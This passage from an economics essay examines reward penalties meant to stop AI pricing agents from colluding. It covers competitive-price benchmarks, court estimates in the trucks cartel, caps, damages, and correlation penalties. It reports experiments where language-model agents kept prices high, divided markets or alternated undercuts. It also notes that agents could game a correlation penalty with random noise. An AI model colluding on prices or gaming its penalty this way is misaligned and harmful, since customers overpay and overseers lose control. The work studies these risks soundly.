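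In the cycle, each seller responds only to the price its rival is charging now and ignores how the rival behaved earlier. Strategies of this kind are called Markov perfect, and Hartline, Long and Zhang mention a test for procurement auctions, by Chassang and colleagues, that uses them to define competitive behaviour. But Maskin and Tirole's market has another equilibrium in such strategies, in which both sellers stay at the monopoly price because each expects a cut to set off a price war. A benchmark that counted the cycle as competitive because its strategies are Markov perfect would have to count this equilibrium as competitive too.

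A third candidate, the seller's best reply to whatever its rival actually charges, needs much less information. Seller 1 can check its first-order condition using its own cost, its own share and μ, without knowing c₂. If both sellers charge 1.925, each has a share of 36.5% and the right-hand side of the condition is 1.39, so each can tell that its price is too high to maximise its profit for the period. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, argues that a seller that best-responds is behaving competitively even if its rival is not.

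However, this check measures the seller's conduct, not the price. The best reply to a rival that charges 1.925 is about 1.66, which is 13% above the Nash price, and customers pay the difference whether or not it counts as collusion. The check also depends on the seller's true cost, so an outsider who has to guess that cost can clear a colluding seller by mistake.

Computer scientists also object that the Nash benchmark may be impractical to compute. Hartline reviews a result published by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou in 2009, which shows that under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable amount of time. Hartline concludes that pricing algorithms cannot generally be expected to reach one. He prefers correlated equilibrium, a looser concept that allows the players' actions to depend on related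 information and that a computer can find easily.

This result is about the hardest games, and the pricing games in this literature are not among them. The two logit conditions can be solved with a few rounds of substitution on a pocket calculator. Computation could become an obstacle in a market with thousands of products and complicated demand. In the ordinary case, the difficulty is knowing both costs and the demand formula, because a developer who knew them could compute the benchmark in under a second.

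### How courts estimate it

Courts have long faced this problem. A cartel's customers can claim back the overcharge, which is the difference between what they paid and the "but-for" price they would have paid without the cartel. The consultancy NERA's *Simulation Models for the Quantification of Cartel Damages* describes the but-for price as "inherently unobservable" and divides the ways of reconstructing it into two groups. Structural methods build a model of how the firms compete, fit it to the market, and use it to simulate what would have happened without the cartel. Comparison methods use prices from another time or place. According to the French courts of appeal's *Which economic methods should be used to assess damage* (2024), these prices can come from the same market before or after the infringement, or from a similar market that the infringement did not affect.

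Litigation over the European trucks cartel shows how well this works when the parties have a great deal of data and money. Truck manufacturers, including DAF, colluded on prices from 1997 to 2011. Royal Mail and BT, which had bought DAF trucks, sued in the UK, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2023) heard an economist for each side. The cartel covered the whole EU, which largely ruled out comparison with other countries, so both economists compared the cartel years with the years before and after.

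Both used regression to model the price of a truck based on its production cost, demand and other measurable factors, plus a variable equal to 1 during the cartel and 0 otherwise. The coefficient on that variable estimates how much higher prices were during the cartel than the other factors would explain.

| Economist | Comparison | Estimated effect of the cartel on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey, for Royal Mail and BT | Before and during | 11.6% |
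| Harvey | During and after | 6.7% to 14.7%, depending on the type of truck |
| Neven, for DAF | Before, during and after | −0.7% to −0.5% |
| Neven | During and after | −0.5% to +0.4% |

These models all explained roughly 95% of the variation in truck prices, so their fit could not be used to tell which was right. The economists disagreed about a few modelling choices, the most important being how to treat the exchange rate. DAF sold trucks in Britain for pounds, but most of its costs were in euros. Just as the cartel began, the pound rose from about €1.20 to more than €1.40. If British prices then stayed the same in pounds, DAF earned more euros per truck.

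Harvey converted the prices into euros at the current rate. This amounted to assuming that competition would have removed the extra profit at once, so his model attributed whatever remained to the cartel. Neven used DAF's internal budget rate, which was roughly the previous year's average, so the extra profit appeared in his model only after a delay. The tribunal thought that both approaches could mislead, in opposite directions, and that each favoured the economist's own client. Nobody could say how quickly the truck makers would have cut their prices under competition, because they had not been competing.

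DAF's records before 2004 also contained no costs for individual trucks. In Harvey's model for the early period, a 1% rise in cost went with a price rise of only 0.34%, compared with just over 1% in his model for the later period, which suggests that the early cost figures were poor. The cartel may also have affected prices after it ended, since the manufacturers had already discussed prices for the next generation of trucks, and habits formed in a cartel may outlast it. If so, the later prices were above the competitive level, and using them as a benchmark would understate the overcharge.

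The tribunal settled on 5%, using what English law calls a "broad axe". It said that scoring the experts point by point would be "an exercise in spurious accuracy", and doubted that any regression could resolve the main disputes. Royal Mail had spent about £261 million on the trucks, so 5% comes to about £13 million. Harvey had put the loss at £29.8 million, while Neven's estimates implied no loss.

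A structural model did no better in the same case. DAF argued that higher truck prices would have led makers of trailers and truck bodies to lower their prices, offsetting part of the loss. Neven had no confidential data on those firms' costs or margins, so he built a simulation from assumptions about how they competed. He first estimated the offset at about 25% of the loss for Royal Mail and 51% for BT, then at 6% and 25% after Harvey's criticisms. The tribunal rejected the simulation, observing that a model can be internally consistent and still produce unreliable results.

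The Amsterdam District Court later found a 7% overcharge for the same cartel in *ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2026:3734* (2026), an interim judgment on a separate group of purchasers. The court also found that the cartel kept affecting prices until 30 May 2013, more than two years after it had formally ended. The 5% and 7% figures don't contradict each other, because the purchasers and the data were different. But both figures took years of litigation to reach, even though the European Commission had already established that the cartel existed.

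Harvey's 11.6% and Neven's lowest estimate differ by about 12 percentage points. In the logit duopoly, the monopoly price is 31% above the Nash price, so an error of that size in the benchmark would equal about two-fifths of the difference between the Nash and monopoly prices.

### What an agent could do during training

A reward penalty needs a benchmark every time the agent sets a price, while the agent is still learning. A court has an easier task because it can look back over the whole period and needs only an average. Harvey and Neven agreed that even an estimate specific to Royal Mail and BT would be unreliable because there were too few sales, so they used the average effect on all of DAF's British customers.

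A before-and-after comparison of prices needs a period in which nobody was coordinating. An agent that takes over from a human manager may have one, if the manager was not colluding and costs, demand and the number of rivals have not changed much since. The benchmark also goes out of date over time. If the developer re-estimates it from recent prices, it will rise when both sellers' prices drift upwards together, which weakens the penalty when it is needed.

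A developer whose agent sets prices in many towns could try to estimate the competitive price by comparing one town with another. But if similar software sets prices in the comparison towns, those prices may also be above the competitive level. If people set them, the developer still has to account for every difference in local demand and rivals' costs. The study of German petrol stations was a comparison of this kind, and it produced an average effect across many local markets, not a competitive price for any one station.

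A structural model looks the most promising, because an agent can learn a good deal about demand by varying its price and its seller knows its own cost, but the model also needs the rival's cost. Economists often infer a firm's cost from its price by solving the first-order condition for cost, which gives c₂ = p₂ − μ/(1 − q₂). This assumes that the rival is pricing competitively, which is what is in doubt.

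Suppose both sellers in the logit duopoly have costs of 1 and charge 1.925, and seller 1's agent knows the demand formula perfectly. From its rival's price, the agent infers that the rival's cost is 1.53. It then solves the two first-order conditions with costs of 1 and 1.53 and calculates its own competitive price as about 1.64, when the true figure is 1.473. The agent would see that 1.925 was too high, but it would count more than a third of the collusive markup as competitive, and it would count even more that way if its rival's price were higher.

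### When the benchmark can be known

Developers know the competitive price exactly in a simulation, which is why Garra's penalty can take the Nash price as an input. A developer could train an agent in a simulator with such a penalty and then deploy it. The simulator's competitive price would match the real market's as long as the simulator had the right costs, demand and number of sellers. The table of competitive prices above shows how far the price moves when one of these is wrong.

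Firms also keep cost records, and a developer can usually see its own client's, which supply one of the two costs in a duopoly if they are accurate. The truck cases give some reason to doubt that they are. The Competition Appeal Tribunal describes an internal DAF document that said a new generation of trucks cost nearly the same to make as the previous one. DAF nevertheless raised the internal cost figure to "an artificial higher level" to support its target for prices and margins. A benchmark based on that figure would have risen along with the price it was meant to test. CDC's *Amsterdam District Court rules that Trucks cartel led to price overcharge* (2026) reports that the judges in the Dutch case considered the manufacturers' internally constructed cost series problematic, partly for this sort of reason. CDC was the claimant and is hardly neutral, but its account is consistent with the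 DAF document.

A platform that supplies pricing software to many competing sellers is better able to compute the competitive price, since it may have everyone's costs. Hartline and colleagues suggest that if sellers report their costs to such a platform and the software logs them, a regulator could require prices that are competitive for the reported costs. The platform could compute this price without showing any seller its rivals' costs. But sellers would gain by exaggerating their costs. If both sellers in the logit duopoly reported costs of 1.53, the monopoly price would pass as competitive.

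The benchmark is therefore most reliable where an outsider can check every seller's cost. Wholesale electricity probably comes closest. Engineers know roughly how much fuel a gas or coal plant burns per unit of power, and fuel prices are public, so an analyst can estimate what most plants would charge if they were competing. Even there, the method works badly for hydroelectric dams. The water is free, but water used today can't generate power to sell tomorrow, so its true cost depends on the price the owner expects tomorrow.

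## Penalising high prices

The simplest reward penalty depends only on the price the agent charges. The developer can apply it without knowing the rival's policy, but still has to decide which prices are too high and lacks the knowledge to do so.

### A cap, a rising fine and a fine on the excess

A fixed cap imposes a large penalty on the agent in any period in which its price exceeds a ceiling. If the ceiling in the logit duopoly is 1.6, prices above 1.6 disappear, but prices between the competitive (Nash) price of 1.473 and 1.6 go unpenalised. Two sellers that both charge 1.6 have gone 28% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, and they collect 43% of the extra profit. They also need little patience to keep charging 1.6. Grim trigger sustains the monopoly price only when δ is at least 0.4, but it sustains 1.6 when δ is as low as about 0.1, because a seller gains so little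 by undercutting a rival at that price.

A developer could avoid picking a ceiling by making the fine grow with the price, but this can raise prices. If the fine is 10% of revenue, the agent's reward is (0.9p − c)q, which equals 0.9(p − c/0.9)q. The agent then prices as though its cost had risen from 1 to 1.11, and the competitive price rises from 1.473 to 1.573.

A fine of t × p per period, however much the seller sells, pushes prices down, but the developer has to choose t. If t were about 0.42, sellers that coordinate perfectly would charge 1.473, while competing sellers would charge about 1.07, barely above cost. So the right fine depends on whether the sellers are colluding, which the developer doesn't know.

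The most precise version fines the agent for charging anything except the competitive benchmark, p*. Let M be the most a seller could earn in one period, which is 0.552 in the logit duopoly, when the rival has priced itself out of the market. From any period onward, the agent's profits are worth at most

M + δM + δ²M + … = M / (1 − δ).

If the fine for a single departure from p* is larger than this, it exceeds any profit that could follow from the departure. Charging p* in every period always earns some profit, so it is the agent's best plan whatever the rival does. With δ = 0.95, a fine of 11.1 is enough.

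This solves the problem for a developer who knows p*. But the proof holds for any price above cost, not only the competitive one, so a developer who entered 1.925 by mistake would get two agents that charge the monopoly price and are penalised for competing.

A gentler rule penalises only prices above p* and leaves the agent free to charge less. It works if both sellers have it, because neither gains by cutting its price when both are at the Nash price. The rule depends on the benchmark just as much.

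### How a cartel responds to damages

Antitrust law already has a penalty on the excess, in the form of damages. Harrington (2005), in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, worked out how a cartel would set its prices if it expected to pay them. In each period the cartel members charge P, and each member's potential damages X grow with the overcharge:

Xₜ = βXₜ₋₁ + γ(Pₜ − P̂)qₜ.

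Here P̂ is the but-for price, γ is the multiple of the harm that a court awards, and β is below 1 because old evidence deteriorates. The authorities may detect the cartel in any period, and each member then pays X and a fixed fine.

Harrington first assumed that detection depends on how high the price is. Under that assumption, the cartel's best plan was to jump to a high price and lower it gradually. But known cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine raised their prices over many periods. He therefore made detection depend mainly on price changes, which buyers are likely to notice. In that version, the cartel's price rises slowly and then levels off.

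The fixed fine doesn't affect where the price levels off, because once the price is steady, charging slightly more changes neither the fine nor the chance of paying it. If the fine is the only penalty, the cartel ends up charging the full monopoly price, although a large enough fine can stop the cartel from forming. Damages lower the final price because they rise with the overcharge.

Harrington's oddest result is that a lower but-for price makes the cartel charge more. The logit duopoly shows why. Suppose expected damages come to half the overcharge. Each colluding seller's reward is then

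(p − 1)q − 0.5(p − P̂)q = 0.5[p − (2 − P̂)]q,

so the pair prices as though its cost were 2 − P̂. With the correct benchmark of 1.473, that cost is 0.527 and the colluding price falls from 1.925 to 1.817. With a stricter benchmark of 1.2 it falls only to 1.875. With a benchmark of 1, equal to cost, it doesn't fall at all, because the damages are then a fixed share of profit and the price that maximises profit also maximises half of it.

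The effect arises because damages are the overcharge multiplied by the units sold, so a cartel can reduce them by selling less. It reverses if damages are based instead on the number of units buyers would have bought at the but-for price, and it weakens if high prices make detection much more likely. Still, a developer who sets the benchmark low as a precaution could end up with higher prices.

Sellers may also influence the benchmark. Harrington's *Post-Cartel Pricing During Litigation* shows that standard US methods of calculating damages give firms a reason to keep prices high after a cartel ends, because this raises the estimated but-for price. An agent has the same incentive if its developer estimates the benchmark from the agent's recent prices.

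### Competitive prices that trigger the penalty

Suppose both sellers' costs rise from 1 to 1.4, perhaps because they buy from the same wholesaler. The equation for the Nash price now gives

1.4 + 0.25 [1 + 1 / (1 + e^((1.818 − 2)/0.25))] = 1.818.

If the developer's penalty still uses the old benchmarks, this price scores

(1.818 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.76

on the price-based collusion index. The sellers are competing as hard as before, yet they score higher than the Q-learning pairs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, which averaged 0.668. If they obeyed the penalty and charged 1.473, each seller's profit would drop by about 80%. Had costs risen to 1.5, they would lose money on every sale.

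Other ordinary changes have similar effects:

| Situation | Competitive price | Index if the benchmark stays at 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' costs rise to 1.4 | 1.818 | 0.76 |
| Each seller has stock for only 30% of potential buyers | 2.072 | 1.32 |
| This seller's product is better (a = 2.75 instead of 2) | 1.855 | 0.85 |
| This seller has no rival | 1.802 | 0.73 |

The result is most extreme when stock is short. Both sellers then sell out at any common price below 2.072, so neither has a reason to charge less, and the competitive price is higher than a monopolist with plenty of stock would charge. Holding the price at 1.473 would not create more stock, and more than a third of the people who wanted to buy at that price would go without.

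If one seller's product is better, its competitive price rises to 1.855 and its rival's falls to 1.344. A penalty on prices above 1.473 would then punish the better seller for charging its competitive price and let the other overcharge by almost 10%. Fish and colleagues recalculated the competitive price for each seller in this unequal market and found that both sellers' language-model agents charged more than that.

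A seller without a rival can't collude, and charging a high price without colluding is generally lawful. Under the penalty, its price of 1.802 would still count as strong evidence of collusion.

### Collusion that stays under the cap

A developer could avoid many of these false positives by setting the cap higher. A cap of 1.82 would allow for a cost increase to 1.4. But if costs stayed at 1, two sellers could charge 1.82 without penalty and collect 93% of the extra profit available from collusion.

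The cap might also help sellers coordinate. Sellers that cannot talk have to settle on one of many possible high prices, and a published ceiling gives them an obvious choice, which economists call a focal point. The best-known evidence comes from American credit cards in the 1980s, when many states limited the interest rate banks could charge.

In the working paper *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2001), well over half of the credit card issuers charged exactly their state's maximum interest rate. This doesn't establish collusion, since a bank will also charge the ceiling if the ceiling is binding, meaning that the bank's competitive rate is above it. A statistical model designed to separate the two cases indicated that a significant proportion of issuers charged the ceiling even though it wasn't binding. Tacit collusion was more likely in concentrated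 markets and less likely where the ceiling was higher. New issuers entered more where the model indicated collusion and less where it indicated a binding ceiling, as we'd expect if collusion was keeping margins high. The published version (Knittel and Stango, 2003, *American Economic Review*) concludes that such collusion was common early in the decade and became harder to sustain as the market became national.

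Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan (2024), in *Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?*, add evidence from about 200 banks between 1975 and 1982. Most reported that their most common card rate was 18%, the legal maximum for roughly 80% of issuers. To test whether the ceiling explained why rates did not move, they looked at how banks whose lowest card rate was under 18% responded when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut interest rates. For each percentage point of the cut, the lowest rates fell by about 0.3 points on personal loans and 0.45 on car loans, but card rates did not fall. This is good evidence that banks weren't competing on card rates, but it cannot establish that the ceiling was the reason.

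Linking the cap to cost would solve the problem of the cost increase in the example above, but the cap may still serve as a focal point. *The impact of maximum markup regulation on prices* (Genakos, Koutroumpis and Pagliero) studies a market where the law limited sellers' markups. Wholesale and retail prices fell after the government abolished the limits. The paper treats this as indirect evidence that wholesalers had used the maximum markup to coordinate. Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* describes research linking petrol price ceilings in eastern Canada to higher prices, although the researchers lacked the firm-level data to confirm collusion.

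By contrast, *Collusion through price ceilings?* reports laboratory experiments on markets designed to make a focal-point effect as likely as possible. Collusion was no more likely with a ceiling than without one, and the one-shot Nash equilibrium predicted prices fairly well. So a cap does not reliably cause collusion. The field evidence is still a reason to worry about publishing a cap in a market where the same few sellers compete for years, and a penalty threshold shared by several developers could act as a focal point in the same way.

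### Pricing agents that read their instructions

Researchers building on the work of Fish and colleagues have tried a penalty on high prices with language models. Each agent asks a language model for one price per period. The request contains the seller's cost, both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, the seller's own sales and profits, and the model's notes from the previous period. It omits the demand formula and the fact that the rival is a program.

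Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, here called the profit prompt and the sales prompt. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt also told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability, while the sales prompt encouraged riskier experiments and added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. They ran each prompt 21 times with GPT-4 and averaged prices over the last 50 of 300 periods. The sales prompt produced an average price of 1.689, nearly halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The profit prompt produced higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly price. When they repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, the average was 1.79.

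The researchers also tested whether the agents' notes affected the prices they set. They returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked for the price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Telling agents with a version of the sales prompt to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference, although theory predicts that impatient sellers will find collusion harder to sustain.

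These models are no longer being trained, and they see profit only as a figure in the prompt. For them, a reward penalty is therefore a deduction from that figure.

In Garra's repetition with DeepSeek-V3.1, the profit prompt again led to higher prices, but another of the original findings reversed. Fish and colleagues had measured responsiveness with a regression that predicts an agent's price from its own last price and its rival's. When the rival's last price was higher by 1, an agent's price was higher by 0.103 with the profit prompt and by 0.022 with the sales prompt. This fits the idea that agents which respond more to each other keep prices higher. In Garra's version, the figures were 0.077 with the profit prompt and 0.165 with the sales prompt, so the agents that set lower prices responded more to their rivals.

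### A penalty that worked

Garra then applied a penalty inspired by Harrington's model of damages. In place of profit πᵢ, the agent sees

πᵢ − φXᵢ,

where φ represents the chance of detection and Xᵢ the seller's accumulated damages. Garra calculates them in three steps:

- z = (average price of the two sellers − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)
- φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, z̄ − 0.2) + 0.5 × any rise in z since the last period
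- Xᵢ = 0.9 × previous Xᵢ + 0.15 × max(0, pᵢ − 1.473) × qᵢ

z̄ is the average of z over the last 25 periods. The penalty starts in period 25, and φ cannot exceed 1. Garra subtracts the expected damages in every period instead of imposing occasional large fines at random, which makes the results less noisy.

Suppose, for example, that both sellers hold their price at 1.730 in a market of 100 potential buyers. Each sells 42.7 units and earns 31.2. The index z is 0.57, which makes φ about 0.32. The damages settle at 16.5, so the penalty is about 5.2 and the agent's profit after the penalty is 26.0.

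Garra compared this penalty with two alternatives. One was a one-sentence warning in the prompt that a regulator monitors the market and may penalise sustained high prices. The other was the random third seller, whose prices stay close to 1.473. Each combination of prompt and treatment had seven runs.

| Treatment | Average price, profit prompt | Index, profit prompt | Runs above Nash, profit prompt | Index, sales prompt |
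|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | −0.166 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | −0.044 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | −0.091 |
| Random entrant | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | −0.571 |

The index for the random entrant uses the lower Nash and monopoly prices with a third seller, 1.389 and 1.563. Under both prompts, prices ended below even that Nash price, so the agents were charging less than would have maximised their profit. Garra does not treat this as the ideal result. Adding a real competitor is also a much larger intervention than changing one agent's reward.

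The expected-damages penalty brought the prices of agents with the profit prompt close to the competitive price, and took an average of only 4.7% of their gross profit in the last 50 periods. Garra did not tell the agents about the penalty, and a keyword search of their notes found no clear sign that they had worked it out.

Their notes did change, however. The group of sentences most typical of the profit prompt now described stable coordination around $1.47, almost exactly the Nash price. Agents with the profit prompt did not become less responsive to each other. Their coefficient on the rival's last price rose from 0.169 to 0.434, though the second estimate is imprecise. With the sales prompt, where prices were below the Nash level even without a penalty, the coefficient fell from 0.421 to 0.181. The agents with the profit prompt seem to have kept following each other's prices, while the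 penalty changed the level at which they settled. If so, a wrong number in the formula might have become the price they settled on.

### What the experimenter had to supply

Garra's result is strong evidence against the claim that changing an agent's reward cannot reduce emergent collusion. But the experiment was small, with one model and seven runs per condition, and Garra chose the constants to give a reasonable level of enforcement. Prices also fell further than we would expect from the formula alone. Two sellers that coordinated perfectly under this penalty would do best at a price of about 1.65, where each would see a profit of 26.9, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price. Garra's agents didn't find that outcome, but more capable ones might.

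The penalty also applied to both sellers, and φ depends on the average of their prices. A developer could calculate that average where rivals post their prices, but could change only its own agent's reward. Garra did not test a penalty on one seller alone. Fish and colleagues paired an agent using the profit prompt with one using the sales prompt. The profit-prompt agent charged less than it did against a copy of itself, but it still charged more and earned less than its rival. That is encouraging for a developer who restrains its own agent, although both prices stayed above the Nash level.

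The formula's largest requirement is the Nash and monopoly prices, 1.473 and 1.925. Garra calculated both from the demand formula and the sellers' costs, which never changed during the experiment. The experiment therefore successfully tested a penalty with a known benchmark, the case in which the proof above already shows that a penalty can work.

If costs rose to 1.4 and nobody updated the formula, competing sellers would charge 1.818 and earn 16.8 each, and the penalty would settle at 9.8, or 58% of their profit. Two sellers with costs of 1 that colluded at the full monopoly price would lose only 48% of theirs.

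## Penalising prices that move together

A developer who can't tell whether a price is too high might look at how it moves instead. Colluding sellers coordinate, so their prices might be expected to rise and fall together, and a program can measure that without a competitive benchmark. Seller 1's reward would be

r₁ = π₁ − λ × max(0, ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between seller 1's prices and its rival's over the last W periods. Correlation is 1 when the two prices always move in step, 0 when they move independently and −1 when they always move in opposite directions.

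With W = 20 periods, two unrelated prices will typically show a correlation of about 0.23, positive or negative, by chance. With W = 100, the figure falls to 0.10, but the agent is then penalised for prices it set long ago, which makes it harder to learn what caused the penalty. Prices that drift upwards during training will also correlate, whatever the reason. Correlating price changes instead of price levels would help with this drift, but not with the problems below.

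### Why competing sellers' prices move together

The simplest reason is a shared cost. Harrington gives the example of petrol stations that buy at the same wholesale price. When crude oil gets more expensive, competing stations will all raise their prices by about the same amount at about the same time. Collusion can produce the same pattern of prices if one station raises its price as an invitation to collude and the others accept by matching it. In the logit duopoly, if both sellers' costs move together between 1 and 1.4, their competitive prices move together between 1.473 and 1.818, and ρ is 1.

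Competitive prices move together even when costs don't. Suppose each seller's cost is 1 or 1.4 with equal probability, independently of the other's, and both sellers know both costs. There are four equally likely cases:

| Seller 1's cost | Seller 2's cost | Seller 1's competitive price | Seller 2's competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.473 | 1.473 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.597 | 1.759 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1.759 | 1.597 |
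| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.818 | 1.818 |

The two price columns have a correlation of 0.64 because a rise in either seller's cost raises both competitive prices. Garra's language-model agents also followed each other's prices closely, although many of their runs ended nearer the Nash price than the monopoly price.

Shared knowledge of demand also makes sellers' prices move together. Hartline and colleagues give the example of business hotels, which all charge more on weekdays, so their prices correlate over any window of a few weeks. They argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid this, because every competing seller should measure demand, and demand often changes for all of them at once.

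Private information can also make prices move together. Suppose two hotels each have their own forecast of whether demand will be strong or weak, and each forecast is right 80% of the time. If strong and weak demand are equally likely, the forecasts err independently, and each hotel charges more when its forecast is strong, their prices have a correlation of 0.36. If both hotels buy the same forecast from the same supplier, the correlation is 1. A developer who sees only prices doesn't know which forecasts the hotels had.

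Game theorists call the outcomes that competition can produce in this way Bayes-correlated equilibria. To define the set, imagine a mediator who knows the state of demand and privately recommends a price to each seller. The recommendations can depend on demand and on each other in any way. They form a Bayes-correlated equilibrium if no seller can expect to earn more by charging a different price, given what it learns from its own recommendation. Hartline gives a short proof that these equilibria are exactly the outcomes that competing sellers could reach with some arrangement of private information, which takes the place of the mediator's recommendations.

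The limited-capacity version of Harrington's two-price game has both a high-price and a low-price equilibrium. If both firms price high on sunny days and low on rainy ones, their prices have a correlation of 1, yet neither firm could gain by changing its price on either kind of day.

Some high-price outcomes are not Bayes-correlated equilibria. In the standard logit duopoly, for example, joint monopoly pricing is not one because each seller would earn more by undercutting the other. This reason does not depend on the correlation between their prices.

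### Cartels with steady prices

If two sellers both charge 1.925 in every period, their prices have no variance, so the formula for correlation divides zero by zero. The developer has to choose a value to use instead. Using 0 lets the sellers collude without penalty, while using 1 also penalises competing sellers whenever costs and demand are steady.

Real cartels can have unusually steady prices. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, studied suppliers that had rigged their bids to sell frozen perch to a US military purchasing centre in the late 1980s. They compared prices before and after the conspiracy collapsed:

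| Dollars per pound | During the conspiracy | After it collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 3.54 | 2.97 |
| Standard deviation of price | 0.078 | 0.283 |
| Standard deviation of cost (fresh perch) | 0.114 | 0.173 |

The price fell by 16%, while its standard deviation rose by 263%. Costs also varied more after the collapse, but not nearly enough to explain the change. The price began to follow the cost of fresh fish more closely, as it would under competition. If each supplier's own prices behaved like this average, a correlation penalty would have applied mainly to the competitive period.

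Abrantes-Metz and colleagues therefore proposed the opposite test, a screen for high prices with little variation. They applied it to 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002 and found no suspicious clusters. That could mean the stations were competing or the screen had missed collusion, and the researchers doubted whether screening was a good use of enforcement resources. Looking for similar prices had worked no better. In the 1970s a US Department of Justice unit investigated identical bids in government auctions for six years without uncovering a single conspiracy.

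A penalty on low variance would also be easy for software to avoid. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues argue that disguising steady prices would be costly for a cartel if changing or coordinating prices is costly, but a pricing agent can change its price almost for free. Suppose two sellers at the monopoly price each independently add or subtract 0.05 at random in every period. Their prices then vary with a correlation of about 0, and they lose only about 0.5% of their profit. They can still punish undercutting if they ignore price changes within that range.

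### Taking turns and dividing markets

Some collusion makes prices move in opposite directions. Suppose two suppliers take turns winning contracts, with the chosen winner bidding 100 and the other bidding 110. Their bids have a correlation of −1, so the penalty is zero. Something similar can happen without an agreement. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that two language-model agents selling identical products alternated between restoring a high price and undercutting it, and shared the profit almost equally. The market price was 0.29, while the most competitive three-seller markets in the study ended near 0.11.

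Penalising negative correlation as well would catch the two suppliers, but it would also catch some sellers that are competing. When one seller in the logit duopoly improves its product, its competitive price rises and its rival's falls.

Sellers can also avoid competing for the same customers. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two language-model agents ran firms that could each make two goods, A and B. The agents chose quantities, and the price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity. In the main setting, firm 1 could make A for 40 and B for 50 per unit, and firm 2 had the reverse costs. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the game would last 50 rounds. They saw the last 15 rounds of market data and could leave notes for themselves. Lin and colleagues tested six models, always pairing a model with itself.

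If the firms compete, the cheaper producer of each good sells about 47 units and the other about 27, at a price of 63. If they divide the markets perfectly, each firm sells 60 units of its cheaper good at a price of 70, and its profit rises from about 1,444 to 1,800 per round. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each agent became the only seller of one good. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its competitive level, compared with 67% under full collusion.

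A correlation penalty has nothing to measure here, because a firm that has stopped selling a good has no price for it.

The experiment's instructions may have encouraged this outcome by telling the agents that making very little of a product, or none, could be justified if that earned more, especially when its cost was high. But GPT-4.1 agents also divided the markets in a run where the costs were 49 and 50. At those costs, competing firms would have split each market almost equally.

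Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the experiment with three newer models, in matched and mixed pairs. Market division was severe in 50% of 90 runs. It was severe in 44% when the instructions prohibited collusion, but in only 5.6% when a monitoring program issued warnings, fines of up to a full round's profit and occasional suspensions.

This is good evidence that financial penalties can work on language-model agents, but it doesn't support a penalty on correlation. The monitor used four signals: firms changing their quantities in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying close together, one firm dominating a good, and a firm specialising in one good. Once two firms have fully divided the markets, they no longer trigger the first two signals, because one firm's quantity of each good is zero and the other's is large. The reduction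 therefore probably came from the signals for dominance and specialisation, which the researchers also used to measure success. The monitor also needed both firms' quantities, and its thresholds came from competitive and monopoly outcomes that the researchers could calculate.

### A penalty that the rival controls

Suppose seller 1 sets a new price every Monday, based only on its own cost, and seller 2 copies that price a day later. The two prices match on six days out of seven. If seller 1's cost varies independently from week to week, the correlation between the prices is about 0.86. If seller 2 instead based its prices on its own unrelated costs, the correlation would be about zero. Seller 1 behaves identically in both cases, but its penalty is about 0.86λ in the first and almost zero in the second.

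Seller 1's agent can't stop its rival from copying it, but it can escape the penalty by adding random noise to its price or by holding the price constant when its cost changes. If λ is large enough, the agent will learn to do one of these, though neither makes it compete harder. Hartline and colleagues say that a definition of non-collusion must be unilateral, meaning that a seller can satisfy it whatever other sellers do, and the correlation penalty fails that requirement.

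### Staggered price cuts

US courts do not treat parallel price movements as sufficient proof of collusion. Harrington considers what would happen if they did. Two competing firms whose costs fell at the same time would normally both cut their prices at once, but one might delay its cut to avoid looking coordinated.

In the logit duopoly, buyers would pay for the delay. Suppose both sellers' costs fall from 1.4 to 1. Without a penalty, both competitive prices fall from 1.818 to 1.473. If seller 2 instead stays at 1.818 for a while, seller 1's best reply is to cut only to 1.621. The average buyer then pays about 14% more than if both sellers had cut their prices fully. While it waits, seller 2 earns 0.222 per period, almost the same as the 0.223 it would earn at the new competitive prices, and seller 1 earns 0.371. Sellers therefore have little reason to object to a rule that makes them take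 turns cutting prices.

Harrington also warns that an inaccurate test weakens deterrence, because firms that compete may be punished almost as often as firms that collude. The correlation penalty can go further and make collusion easier to sustain. Suppose costs vary slightly and both sellers' agents have the penalty, with λ = 0.1. Competing sellers' prices follow their common costs, so each seller's reward falls from 0.223 to 0.123. Colluding sellers that hold their prices at 1.925 pay nothing. A price war is now a harsher punishment, because the sellers start paying the penalty when they return to competitive prices. The discount factor that grim trigger needs falls from about 0.40 to

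(0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.123) = 0.26.

### Removing the effect of costs and demand

The developer could instead penalise only the correlation between prices that costs and demand do not explain. The developer would use a regression to predict each seller's price from costs and demand, then correlate the two sellers' residuals, which are the actual prices minus the predicted ones. If only the common cost changes and the regression captures its effect, competing sellers have residuals of zero and receive no penalty.

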